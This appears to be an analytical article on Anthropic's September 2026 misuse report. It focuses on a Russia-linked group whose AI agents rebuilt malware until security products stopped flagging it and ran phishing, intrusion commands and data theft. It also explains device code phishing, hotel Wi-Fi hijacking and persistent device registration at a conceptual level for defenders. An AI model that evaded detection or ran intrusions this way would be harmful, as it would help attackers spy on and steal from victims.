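# AI-driven malware adaptation and kill-chain coverage in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report

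## What the report covers and the terms it uses

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, has a Threat Intelligence team that investigates misuse of those models and publishes case studies. After three such reports in 2025, the team published Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) on 10 September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) confirms the date. The report covers activity that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two findings from its cyber cases matter to network defenders. One espionage group had AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results) rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Several groups also used AI across most stages of an intrusion, from picking targets to stealing data.

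Cyber operations are one of seven areas of harm the report covers. The other six are influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, which in the report's cases was done without permission.

The attackers in the cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and only one case in the report, a distillation case, involved either. The cyber cases therefore show what attackers achieved with less capable models. Anthropic says safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. That may explain why Anthropic found no such activity, but some misuse may also have gone undetected.

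Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel activity it had found so far, and it writes that they "aren't typical misuse". A separate Anthropic analysis gives some idea of the larger pool. It drew on 832 accounts that the company had banned for breaking the cyber rules in its usage policy between March 2025 and March 2026. The September report covers only about half a dozen cyber groups at length, which is too few to work out how common their methods are.

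### The kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK

The phrase "kill chain" comes from the military. American targeting doctrine divides an attack into finding a target, fixing its location, tracking it, aiming at it, engaging it and assessing the result, and a failure at any point interrupts the rest. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, carried the idea over to computer intrusions. All three worked at Lockheed Martin, the American defence manufacturer, and they were writing about well-resourced groups that try to get into the same networks for years. Their kill chain has seven stages:

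1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses a target and reads up on it, for instance on public websites.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder prepares an ordinary-looking file that carries malware.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, perhaps as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code starts to run, either through a software flaw or because a person opened something.
5. Installation: an implant, meaning malware that keeps access and collects data, settles on the device.
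6. Command and control: the implant contacts a server that the intruder runs and waits for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what the intrusion was for, which usually means copying data out.

Each stage depends on the ones before it. An implant that never arrives cannot contact its server, and an intruder who cannot reach the implant cannot use it to retrieve files. Because the intruder must complete all seven stages in order, Hutchins and colleagues claim that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain".

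Invented numbers can illustrate the strength and limits of this effect. Suppose an intruder has a 90% chance of getting through each of seven stages, given success at the earlier ones. The chance of getting through all seven is 0.9⁷, or just under half. If the defender cuts the chance at one stage to 10%, the overall chance drops to about 5%. But an intruder who can make twenty independent attempts still has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. The value of the block therefore depends largely on whether it still holds at the next attempt and how much effort that attempt takes.

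Hutchins and colleagues thought that repeated attempts would favour the defender, because intruders reuse their tools and methods. Their evidence is a case from March 2009, when defenders at Lockheed Martin caught three malicious emails and traced them to one campaign. The first two came a day apart and exploited a known but unpatched flaw in Adobe's PDF software. The third arrived on 23 March with a new sender, a new subject and a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the vendor and so without a fix. But the intruders had sent it through the same internet address as the second email, packed the malware by the same method and included an identical backdoor. The defenders had recorded those traces from the earlier attempts, and they stopped the third email at delivery.

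It is one case, picked by the people who proposed the model. The model rests on the economic premise that intruders reuse tools and servers because building new ones each time would cost too much. If AI makes new tools nearly free, that premise weakens, and so does some of the advantage that defenders are supposed to gain from the model.

The seven stages also fit some intrusions better than others. Someone who signs in with a stolen password needs no weaponised file and may never install anything, and many of the attackers Anthropic describes got in with stolen credentials. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods, handles such cases more easily. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began it in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". Getting account passwords is a tactic, and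 each way of getting them is a technique.

MITRE lists 15 tactics for business networks. They run from reconnaissance and initial access, through lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on the network), to exfiltration (stealing data) and impact (damage or disruption). The October release described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under those tactics, including some new techniques that involve AI. Older texts count 14 tactics because they predate April 2026, when MITRE split "defense evasion" into two tactics, one for hiding from security tools and one for breaking them.

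The two schemes differ in level of detail and in order. The kill chain is a sequence, while ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order and a single intrusion need not include them all because, as MITRE explains, an attacker's goals change along the way. MITRE regards the two schemes as complementary.

How much of an intrusion AI "covers" depends on the scheme used to describe it. An attacker who consulted a model once at each of Lockheed Martin's seven stages would cover the whole kill chain, but might use the model for only seven of ATT&CK's 227 techniques. Anthropic uses "kill chain" loosely. It sorts the Russian group's use of AI under reconnaissance, initial access, collection and exfiltration, and maintaining access. These headings are closer to ATT&CK's tactics than to Lockheed Martin's stages.

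### Signatures, behaviour and indicators of compromise

Much security software recognises malware by its signature, a fixed pattern such as a file's fingerprint or a stretch of code. People also call this static detection, because the software can check a file without running it. Behavioural detection relies on what a program or an intruder does on a system, whatever the file looks like.

A malicious program might copy every document on a laptop to an outside server. A security company that obtains the program can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes, and set its products to block any file with that hash. The program's author can get around the block by making a trivial change and compiling the code again. The new version, or build, does exactly what the old one did but has a different hash.

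A signature based on a longer stretch of code might still match if the malware's author didn't change that stretch. According to *signature*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute NIST, signatures can identify known malware and "some new variants" of it. Behavioural detection works as well as before, because the malware on the laptop is still sending documents to an unfamiliar server at three in the morning. But a backup program does much the same thing, so rules about behaviour flag more innocent activity than a hash does, and someone has to sort through the alarms.

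The hash and the server's address are both indicators of compromise, traces that suggest an attack on a system. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks these traces by how hard they are for an attacker to change, using a scheme called the Pyramid of Pain. Hashes are at the bottom because an attacker can replace one just by recompiling the malware. Internet addresses and domain names come next, because the attacker may have to find a new provider and alter the malware to match. Above those are the marks that an attack leaves in network traffic and on devices, then the attacker's tools, and at the top the attacker's whole way of working. Traces higher in the pyramid tend to stay useful to defenders for longer, but are harder for them to find and describe.

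In January 2023, AlienVault, an open database of threat information, listed about 5.5 million file hashes, roughly 27,000 malware families and 631 groups of attackers, according to Paine and colleagues. That is about 200 hashes per family. The ratio is crude, since the hashes need not all belong to the listed families, but it is consistent with files changing far more often than the tools behind them.

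Hashes are still useful. Attackers do not always change them, and blocking a known one is easy enough for a small firm with no security team. An attacker who does recompile can still fail later. Paine and colleagues give the example of a rebuilt file that runs on the victim's machine but cannot reach its server because the defenders have blocked the server's domain name. In kill chain terms, the new build gets past a check at installation, and the intrusion stops at command and control.

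The 2023 document by Paine and colleagues took the pyramid from earlier work. The "pain" in it is mostly human labour, since someone has to rewrite the tool or rent the new server. AI agents take over part of that labour. This clearly makes the bottom of the pyramid easier to change, but it is much less clear how far up the effect extends.

### Threat groups, uplift and the report's thesis

Anthropic gives each group it investigates a GTG number, short for Generative Threat Group. For example, GTG-20006 is the Russian espionage group that had its malware rebuilt, and GTG-50014 covers people suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. One number can cover people who don't work as a team. Those under GTG-50014 seemed to work separately, with their own tools, but Anthropic grouped them because their methods and aims matched.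 A number also doesn't mean that Anthropic has established who the people are. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, the company promises to name those responsible only "where the evidence allows".

Uplift is what an attacker gains from AI compared with working without it. Anthropic describes it as the additional harm AI made possible, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Speed might show in the hours between a first login and a large theft, scale in the number of victims one person handles at once, and depth in how far an attacker gets into an unfamiliar system.

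Uplift is hard to establish because nobody observed the same attackers trying the same targets without Claude. Anthropic's investigators can count victims and time a theft, but they have to rely on their own judgement of what such an operation used to require. Their statement that a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is therefore an expert estimate, which may well be right but was not tested against a control group.

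Anthropic argues that the risk from AI is "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", where attackers can work faster, against more targets and in greater depth, with fewer resources. Many commentators worry most about AI writing large numbers of exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. Anthropic agrees that this is a danger, but considers it less pronounced. In support, it points out that the attacks used familiar methods, such as phishing, stolen credentials and unpatched devices, and that none depended on an entirely novel technique, though the labour involved had become cheaper.

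This claim is about the relative size of two risks, exploits developed with AI and the use of AI across many stages of an intrusion. Some of the attackers did use Claude to develop exploits, including for previously undocumented flaws, so the cases give no reason to dismiss the worry about exploits. Anthropic also offers no measurement that compares the two risks. The cases can show AI being used in many stages of an intrusion, but not how much harm would have remained if the same attackers had used AI only for exploits.

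### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from activity on its own models. Its investigators can review what a user asked for, what code Claude wrote, and how an agent used its tools. Anthropic says they find suspicious accounts through automated detection, the company's enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, then ban the accounts and share what they have learned. Anthropic may see malware while an attacker is building it, whereas a security company normally sees it after someone has used it.

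Anthropic sees less once the work leaves Claude. It says this most directly about influence operations, where its visibility ends when an operation goes live. It could often see further in the cyber cases, because some attackers had Claude run commands on victims' systems, and Anthropic could see those commands. But an implant already running on someone's laptop can work without Claude, and so can an attacker who switches to another company's model.

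Some of the report's numbers come from the attackers. In the case of fake social media accounts in Malaysia, the operators' dashboard recorded millions of views, a figure Anthropic says it cannot verify. An extortionist's claim about what he controls deserves the same caution.

Banning an account also does not necessarily stop tools already built with it. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the platform stayed in operation because it ran on local equipment with a different model. Similarly, closing an account does not remove an implant from a victim's device. For the rebuilt malware, activity on Claude can show an agent changing a file until the security products in the attacker's own tests stop flagging it. The victim, or the maker of the security products on the victim's computer, is better placed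 to know whether those products missed it as well.

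## Malware rebuilt after detection: the Russian espionage case

GTG-20006, the Russian group, spied mainly on government, military and defence-industry targets in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its own toolkit included two families of Windows implants, a program for stealing saved browser passwords, and software for breaking into phones. The group used AI throughout its operations. The most important finding for makers of security software is that AI agents rebuilt the group's tools when security products began to recognise them.

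### The old cycle and the automated one

Espionage groups have usually written their own tools and used them until security products recognised them. Defenders would eventually obtain a copy, write a signature and send it to their customers. The group then had to rework the tool, and the cycle started again.

A detection signature slowed a determined group down, though it never kept the group out for good. Somebody who understood the code had to work out what the signature matched, change that part without breaking the program, and test the result. Meanwhile, the operators had one fewer tool. Anthropic argues that good detection made spying take more work in this way. The kill chain model rests on much the same premise.

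GTG-20006 used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware. The group had designed them to repeat this until the products stopped detecting the malware, and then to deploy the new build.

Anthropic does not make entirely clear how far the agents worked alone. It writes in one place that they modified and rebuilt the malware autonomously, and in another that "the actor used Claude" to find, change and redeploy whatever security products had flagged. The two descriptions are compatible, since a person may have started the process and left the agents to run it. But Anthropic places GTG-20006 in the middle of its range of autonomy, among attackers who had Claude carry out operations while a person chose each target. It does not say how often someone had to repair a failed rebuild.

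Malware developers automated disguise long before AI agents existed. Antivirus companies were already dealing with viruses that scrambled their own code in the early 1990s, and criminals have long used programs that repackage a malicious file to change its hash. But such a program makes the same kinds of changes each time, so defenders can learn to recognise its output. A model that reads and writes code can respond to a particular detection, more as a programmer would. If GTG-20006's agents did that, the finding is much more novel than if they mostly made small changes that an ordinary script could have made. Anthropic does not describe the changes, perhaps because doing so would help other attackers.

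### The claim about costs

Anthropic concludes from this case that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders". A new detection used to slow an attacker down. An attacker with agents can respond without waiting for a programmer, which "at least in theory" lets them get past detections faster than defenders can develop and release them. The attacker would then need almost no effort to evade a signature that defenders had worked to produce.

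Anthropic states the inversion as something that has already happened, but it qualifies the comparison of speeds on which the inversion rests with "at least in theory". If attackers outpace defenders only in theory, the inversion is theoretical too. The evidence better supports the more careful claim at the start of the same case study. There, Anthropic writes that AI "threatens" to undermine defenders' ability to impose costs through "static detections alone", which is a warning about one kind of detection.

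A cost inversion also depends on what both attackers and defenders spend, and Anthropic gives a figure for neither. Rebuilding malware has very likely become cheaper for attackers who use agents. But security companies can also use AI to analyse samples and write detections, so their costs may be falling too. Without figures for both sides, nobody can say which now spends more each time malware is detected and rebuilt.

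The agents can react only to detections they find out about, so a defender who notices an implant can quietly watch it without prompting them to rebuild it. Defenders can still recognise an unfamiliar file as malware by the servers it contacts or the way it behaves.

Using a commercial model exposed the group's work to Anthropic's investigators. An in-house programmer would probably have been slower, but no outside company would have been watching. The group could avoid this exposure by running a model on its own computers, if it can find one that is capable enough.

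### What Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's text has no numbers for the rebuilding, and several would change how seriously to take it:

- How many rebuilds there were. Three over the whole period would be a curiosity. Three hundred would be a serious problem for any company that relies on signatures.
- How long each one took. To judge whether the agents were faster than defenders, a reader needs a time in hours or days to set beside the time it takes to write and distribute a signature.
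- How often it worked. Some attempts probably failed to get past the security products, and others may have broken the malware.
- Which products the malware got past. Anthropic refers only to "known security defenses". Getting past one free scanner is a smaller achievement than getting past the software that a defence ministry runs.
- How long a new build lasted before a product detected it again.

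Anthropic may have good reasons for some of these omissions. Naming the products would show other attackers where to look for weaknesses. Anthropic also says that it shared intelligence where appropriate with authorities and industry partners, who may have a fuller account. Figures are missing from the September report as a whole, too. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely applauded the report, but notes that Anthropic gave no broader figures for the scale of the misuse it is detecting.

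Anthropic states as fact that the group used Claude to change and redeploy implants after security products had flagged them, so this cycle of detection and rebuilding happened at least some of the time. Anthropic offers no evidence on how often victims' security software missed the changed implants.

### How firmly the evidence points to Russian intelligence

Anthropic writes that its attribution is "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group also known as APT29 and Cozy Bear. The American and British governments attribute the group to the SVR, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

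"Consistent with" means that Anthropic found nothing to contradict the link, which is a weaker claim than having established it. Anthropic's own evidence is that one of the operators speaks Russian and that the group's methods and targets fit espionage connected to the Russian state. Neither points specifically to the SVR, because other Russian agencies also spy on Ukraine. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic is a little less cautious and simply calls the group "a state espionage operator".

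Microsoft (2026) goes further in *CaptiveCrunch*, its public account of a campaign against hotel guests and other travellers, published on 31 July, almost six weeks before Anthropic's report. Microsoft calls the group behind the campaign Storm-2945, which it assesses to be a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. It bases this on overlaps with earlier Midnight Blizzard activity: technical similarities to another sub-group, the same way of extracting email, similar approaches to victims over messaging apps, and similar choices of victim. Similar methods can be misleading evidence, however, and Microsoft acknowledges that part of the campaign resembled an operation it had described in April, which was carried out by Forest Blizzard, a separate Russian group.

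Anthropic ties its case to this campaign by noting that Microsoft had already reported the method GTG-20006 used against hotel guests. Anthropic also lists a program called CloudSyncSvc among the group's Windows malware, and the main implant Microsoft described had almost the same name on victims' computers. It is therefore reasonable to think the two companies are describing the same people, or at least people who shared tools.

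Microsoft and Anthropic did not reach their conclusions independently, however. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic points to public reporting. Their agreement is therefore less convincing than it would be if neither had seen the other's evidence.

The attribution matters to defenders mostly because it affects how widely the finding applies. Midnight Blizzard has years of espionage experience and people who can presumably tell a good rebuild from a bad one. A less skilled group that copied the arrangement might benefit much less.

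### What Microsoft saw of the malware

Microsoft observed Storm-2945 using AI "to support a significant portion of these operations". It does not break this down or explain how it knows, and some of the information may have come from the AI companies that helped. Microsoft does not mention agents that rebuild malware after a detection, but it is more specific about the malware itself.

The main implant, which Microsoft calls CornFlake, gives the operators lasting control of a Windows computer and collects files, keystrokes and passwords. Microsoft saw the group "rapidly iterating" on it. That fits Anthropic's account, but Microsoft doesn't say how many versions there were or when they appeared. It published only one hash for CornFlake, so its list of indicators can't be used to count builds.

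ChocoShell is a separate program that steals passwords and sign-in tokens. Its author commented the code fully, and in some comments refers explicitly to Microsoft's detection signatures and explains the choices made to avoid them. Microsoft suggests that the author "might" have had AI write some of the code, because the comments are detailed and the coding style is consistent. The hedge is sensible because, although language models tend to write such explanatory comments, careful programmers do too.

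Microsoft saw rapid change in one program, CornFlake, and possible signs of AI authorship in another, ChocoShell, but does not report seeing AI rebuild either. The comments about signatures are the closest match to what Anthropic describes, because they show that the code's author, human or AI, had particular detections in mind. They cannot show whether the author was reacting to a recent detection or planning ahead.

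Microsoft also describes a step-by-step form in the group's control panel, which offers another explanation for some of the new builds. An operator could use the form to choose settings and produce a new version of CornFlake, then send it to a computer that was already infected. A builder like this produces a new file, normally with a new hash, each time someone uses it, so a large number of different CornFlake files would not be good evidence that AI had rewritten anything.

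According to both Anthropic and Microsoft, some of the malware stopped infected computers from receiving new detection signatures. A group that could always rebuild its malware before the next signature arrived would have had less need to block them. The blocking may have been an extra precaution, but it suggests that signatures were still hindering the group.

However, Microsoft also found that ChocoShell's author had tried to avoid one of Microsoft's behavioural detections, as well as signatures based on hashes and other features of the file. Microsoft nevertheless lists a range of alerts in its own products for this campaign, most of which respond to what the malware or the intruder does. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) of Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that existing behavioural detection stops AI-written code.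 Both companies have a commercial interest in making these claims.

### Five builds in 25 days

ReversingLabs, a company that sells malware analysis and detection, provides the only count of builds. In 25 days it received five builds of a stager, a small program that prepares a computer for the main malware. Each build had a different hash, so no two were identical. When the company compared them by fuzzy hashing, which measures how similar files are, they fell into two code variants.

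Blocking the first build by its hash would have missed the other four. Detecting similar code might have done much better, because three of the five builds closely resembled another that the company had already received. But fuzzy hashing measures overall similarity, so a small change can remove the feature a particular signature depends on and still leave two files looking much alike.

ReversingLabs rightly says that its data "cannot show whether AI produced" the pattern. It suggests that someone who rebuilds an implant by hand does so a few times, while someone with a model can do so whenever a scanner flags the file. By that standard, five builds in 25 days is not obviously beyond a human programmer, and an ordinary build tool could have produced them much faster. There may have been many more builds, since the company can count only those that reached it.

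ReversingLabs also says that it identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report. If so, the malware did not evade every security company. But Microsoft had described the campaign almost six weeks before Anthropic's report, so ReversingLabs could have classified the malware after Microsoft's publication and still have been weeks ahead of Anthropic. It would be more useful to compare the day each build first appeared with the day a product first detected it, which would show whether the attackers were moving faster than the defenders.

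The outside evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claims that the malware changed, that its developers paid attention to detection, and that the group used AI in its operations. Only Anthropic, which could see the work done on its own models, reports that AI agents rebuilt the malware.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

People also use the term "AI malware" for malware that contacts a model from the victim's device and uses the reply to write new code or decide what to do next. GTG-20006's agents did their work before a build reached a victim, and nothing in the accounts of its implants suggests that they needed a model once they were running.

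Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, reported a shift towards such malware. Attackers in active operations had deployed tools that changed their behaviour while running. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, gives a fuller description and covers three examples. PROMPTFLUX used Google's Gemini model to generate code. HONESTCUE requested code from Gemini to help it change itself and avoid signature-based detection. PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones, sent Gemini a description of what was on the screen and received instructions about where to tap or swipe. Google called the use of AI to disguise malware "often experimental".

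In September, *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) described a more ambitious example, an implant called CLOSEDQUORUM that Cisco's security research arm, Talos, had discovered. The implant uses several language models to choose its next action without an operator. But nobody has confirmed that attackers have used it against a real victim, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026).

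Malware that calls an outside model has to send traffic to an AI service, which a defender may notice. It also needs an API key, which the service can cancel, though PROMPTSPY's operators could supply a new one remotely. Malware that AI has rebuilt beforehand need not contact an AI service, so it looks to the victim's security software like any other unfamiliar program.

Rebuilding in advance probably also has a practical advantage for attackers, who can test a build and discard it if it fails. When malware requests new code from a model during an intrusion, a bad reply may break the malware or draw attention to it, with nobody there to correct the mistake. But code generated during an intrusion could differ from one victim to the next, whereas GTG-20006's loop produced a new build in response to a detection.

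Two other programs in Google's May account are closer to the GTG-20006 case. Attackers with suspected links to Russia used CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM against Ukrainian organisations. Both programs contain harmless filler code, which Google judges a language model wrote to hide their purpose. Google based this on the code itself, including comments in CANFAIL that describe some blocks as unused. As with GTG-20006, the model finished its work before the malware reached a victim. But Google does not report that agents watched for detections and rebuilt the programs in response, which is the new element in Anthropic's case.

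By late 2026 Google's attention had largely moved to agents that conduct attacks from outside the victim's device. CyberInsider, summarising Google's third-quarter tracker, describes agents that ran familiar techniques faster and with less supervision. In *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Markovic (2026) reports the November tracker's finding that attackers had started letting agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions. Google's analysts found that the agent frameworks involved "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. GTG-20006 had used its agents to avoid detection, and Google expects the attack frameworks to become stealthier too as the tools and the models behind them improve.

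## How the same Russian group used AI from reconnaissance to data theft

GTG-20006 rebuilt its malware as part of a much larger spying operation. Anthropic writes that the group "used AI at every point in their operations", and describes how it used AI for reconnaissance, initial access, maintaining access, and collecting and exfiltrating data. The group targeted ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe, with some in the Middle East and Asia. A North African government technology authority was an exception, since most of the targeting related to Ukraine and military drones.

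### Targeted, scanned and compromised organisations

Anthropic gives several counts of organisations, which measure different things:

| What the group did | Organisations affected |
|---|---|
| Targeted them in planning, reconnaissance or live operations | More than 20 |
| Scanned their email and remote-access systems | More than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations |
| Took mail records through a platform for spying on cloud email | At least eight, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental organisation |
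| Copied mailboxes in bulk | At least two makers of drone components |
| Broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi | At least three |
| Took over the central account server | One, the North African authority |

Only the last four rows describe successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which a reader could easily take to mean that the group broke into all of them.

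The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's count of "more than 20" targets includes targets of reconnaissance, yet the group scanned more than two dozen organisations in the Ukrainian government alone. Anthropic probably left some of the scanned organisations out of its count. "More than 20" could also cover a number like 40, but Anthropic would probably have reported a number that high.

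The successful intrusions add up to at least 14 organisations if none appears in two rows, but some may well overlap, and Anthropic gives no total. Dividing 14 by 20 would not give a reliable success rate, because the hotel Wi-Fi companies were a way of reaching other people and may not be among the 20.

### Reconnaissance

The group used AI to identify organisations' email and remote-access systems and to gather public information about them. It used the results to build lists of people to phish. Analysts can do all of this by hand, but doing it for dozens of organisations takes a long time, so AI probably contributed mostly speed and scale.

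At this stage the group had learned about its targets but had not stolen any data. Anthropic does not say how many of the scanned Ukrainian organisations the group later broke into.

A defender would have had little useful evidence of the reconnaissance. Scans show up in the logs of internet-connected systems, but criminals, researchers and commercial services scan those systems all day, so a few more scans rarely stand out. Reading a ministry's public staff list leaves even less of a trace.

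### Initial access

The group used AI workflows for most of a phishing campaign. The workflows researched and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and monitored for victims who fell for them. Anthropic says a person stepped in mainly to refine the workflows' instructions.

The group mainly got in through device code phishing, which abuses a real sign-in process. IMDA's *AI-Enabled Device Code Phishing Campaign* (2026), a Singaporean government advisory about a different campaign, contrasts this technique with conventional phishing, which steals passwords or delivers malware. In device code phishing, the victim unknowingly approves the attacker's access on Microsoft's genuine website, so the common precaution of checking the web address does not help.

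Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard has used this phishing method since August 2024, about 18 months before the AI-supported operations of Storm-2945, the sub-group it holds responsible, began in February 2026. If that attribution is right, the group did not get the method from AI. AI seems to have taken over much of the work of running the campaigns, which is consistent with Anthropic's view that the attacks in its report were familiar but had become cheaper.

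Once the group was inside a network, Claude also ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved from one machine to others. Anthropic says AI executed "portions of the intrusions" under the group's direction.

A defender might have noticed a sign-in that the employee had not started, or one from an unfamiliar place. Microsoft's products have alerts for such sign-ins, and for sign-ins from internet addresses Microsoft has already linked to attackers. The address-based alerts work only until the attacker moves to a new address.

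The group's web domains could also give it away. In *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues examined four that imitated Microsoft services. They concluded with high confidence that one operator ran all four, partly because the registration details matched. They don't say whether AI registered them. But the matching details show that the group was still reusing things it could have changed, and Lockheed Martin's kill chain model relies on attackers doing this.

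### Hotel Wi-Fi as a route to travellers

GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, where officials may be much less protected than at their ministries. It sent guests' internet traffic through its own servers, where it could show them fake updates that carried malware for computers and phones. It also stole guest information from hotel management systems, which it could combine with data from guests' devices to work out which travellers to pursue further. Anthropic says the group was especially interested in people connected with Ukraine, including government officials and drone manufacturers.

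Capraro and colleagues at the security company ReliaQuest published the first public account of the activity in July. They found compromised Wi-Fi equipment in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. The people who had connected through it worked in finance, law, health care, energy and retail, among other industries, and the team concluded that the attackers were targeting business travellers in general.

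ReliaQuest's and Anthropic's accounts can both be right, although they sound like different campaigns. Anyone who controls a hotel's Wi-Fi reaches all of its guests and has to pick out the interesting ones afterwards. ReliaQuest could see who had passed through the compromised equipment, while Anthropic could partly see whom the group was then interested in. What ReliaQuest sees also depends on which organisations it monitors, and because it sells security services to businesses, it will find many business travellers.

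Microsoft found compromised networks in several countries, and many of the networks used similar equipment and management systems. It suggested that the attackers might have had access to services shared by many venues, rather than breaking into each hotel separately. Anthropic's finding that the group had compromised Wi-Fi companies fits this well.

Microsoft says AI supported a significant portion of the hotel operation, but none of the three companies explains which parts AI carried out.

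The Wi-Fi companies were in the best position to notice the intrusion, because the attackers had changed settings on their systems. A traveller's employer would have found it harder to notice, because the interference took place on equipment it did not own. But the attackers were not especially discreet. Capraro and colleagues observed them redirecting every request for a website's address, whereas an earlier Russian campaign had redirected only particular ones. The researchers thought this might point to a less skilled or less careful group.

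### Maintaining access

A stolen sign-in may stop working when the victim changes a password or an administrator ends the session. To get around this, the group used AI to automate registering its own devices with the victim organisation's cloud service as if they belonged to staff. According to Capraro and colleagues, these devices keep their access after a password reset. An organisation that discovered the phishing and reset the employee's password might therefore think it had fixed the problem while the group kept reading the organisation's mail.

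Scheduled jobs also renewed stolen access tokens, which let someone use a service without entering a password again. AI agents monitored the implants on victims' computers and rebuilt them after they were detected.

The registered devices were probably the best clue the group left at this stage. An organisation can check who owns each device on its list, and rebuilding malware doesn't remove a device from that list. Checking is harder for a large ministry with thousands of laptops and phones, particularly if nobody has kept the list up to date. Microsoft says that device registration came before data collection in these phishing campaigns, so a defender who spotted a strange device early enough could have prevented at least some of the theft.

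### Collection and exfiltration

The group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The organising may matter as much as the theft, because intelligence officers have limited time to read stolen email and a model can sort a large collection far faster than they can. Anthropic does not say how well Claude did this, or whether anyone in Russian intelligence found the results useful.

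Drone technology was one of the group's main interests. Besides taking the component makers' mailboxes, it targeted a military drone manufacturer and stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system, which contained the code and tools programmers need to build on the system. The group spent several days taking the system apart and worked out its design, its hardware components and the suppliers it depended on. It also learned about an unannounced product.

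Anthropic says only that the group did this analysis, not that it used Claude to do it. Martin writes that it did use Claude, which is plausible because Claude is good at reading code. There is also no figure for how long skilled engineers would have needed without AI, so the "several days" can't show how much AI helped.

The group also took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Separately, it found flaws in camera-streaming services that let it watch victims' live video. Anthropic does not specify what AI contributed to either effort.

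The largest numbers in the case come from a single intrusion, in which the group used stolen credentials to enter the North African authority's network and took over its central account server. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records and commercial registry data on more than half a million companies. Nothing suggests that the group broke into the companies themselves.

Five weeks after Anthropic's report, the authority had still not been publicly named. The headline of Whitehead (2026), an *ISS* article on the African news site iAfrica, attributes the breach to AI agents, but Anthropic's account of this intrusion does not mention agents. Claude may well have run some of the commands, given what it did elsewhere, but Anthropic has not said so.

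The victims might have noticed large transfers from a server that normally sends little, since copying whole mailboxes moves far more data than reading a few messages. Microsoft's products also raise alerts for activity on a computer that resembles information theft. Theft from a cloud service is harder to spot when the thief has a valid token, because it looks like an employee opening files they are allowed to open. The only sign may be the amount taken, the time of day or an unfamiliar device.

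### What people did and what agents did

Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports Anthropic's view that people were often overseers in these campaigns, with AI doing much of the hands-on work. For GTG-20006, Anthropic's description allows a rough division:

- People made each individual decision about whom to target. They also revised the instructions that drove the phishing workflows and directed the agents' work inside victims' networks.
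- Agents carried out much of the work in between. They gathered information, ran phishing campaigns, executed commands, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malware.
- Scheduled jobs renewed stolen tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no one involved.

It is unclear how many people this took. Anthropic mentions "one of the operators", so there were at least two. Microsoft found that the control panel for the group's implants supported several operators, each with their own account. They could use it to browse an infected computer's files, run commands on it and look through what the malware had collected. A group that had handed everything to agents would have had little use for such a panel, though Microsoft doesn't say how often anyone used these functions.

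"Used AI at every point" therefore doesn't mean that AI ran the operation by itself. The phrase describes where the group used AI, but not how much of each stage AI completed or how often a person had to correct it. It would also be true of a company whose staff use a chatbot in every department, though GTG-20006 clearly went much further than that. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) gives a more measured summary, in which the group used agents at "nearly every stage" and the agents performed some of the tasks autonomously.

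The scheduled jobs are the clearest example of work without human involvement, but they may not have needed much intelligence. An ordinary script can renew a token every hour or copy new files every night. Anthropic does not say whether a model made any decisions while these jobs ran. If Claude only wrote the scripts, they would be evidence that AI helped with programming, but little evidence that it can conduct an intrusion unsupervised.

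Anthropic mainly sees work done on Claude, so its account could overstate or understate AI's role. Anthropic might never know if the operators spent a week choosing targets among themselves, or gave some of the work to another company's model.

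## Data-theft extortion: from stolen credentials to ransom demands

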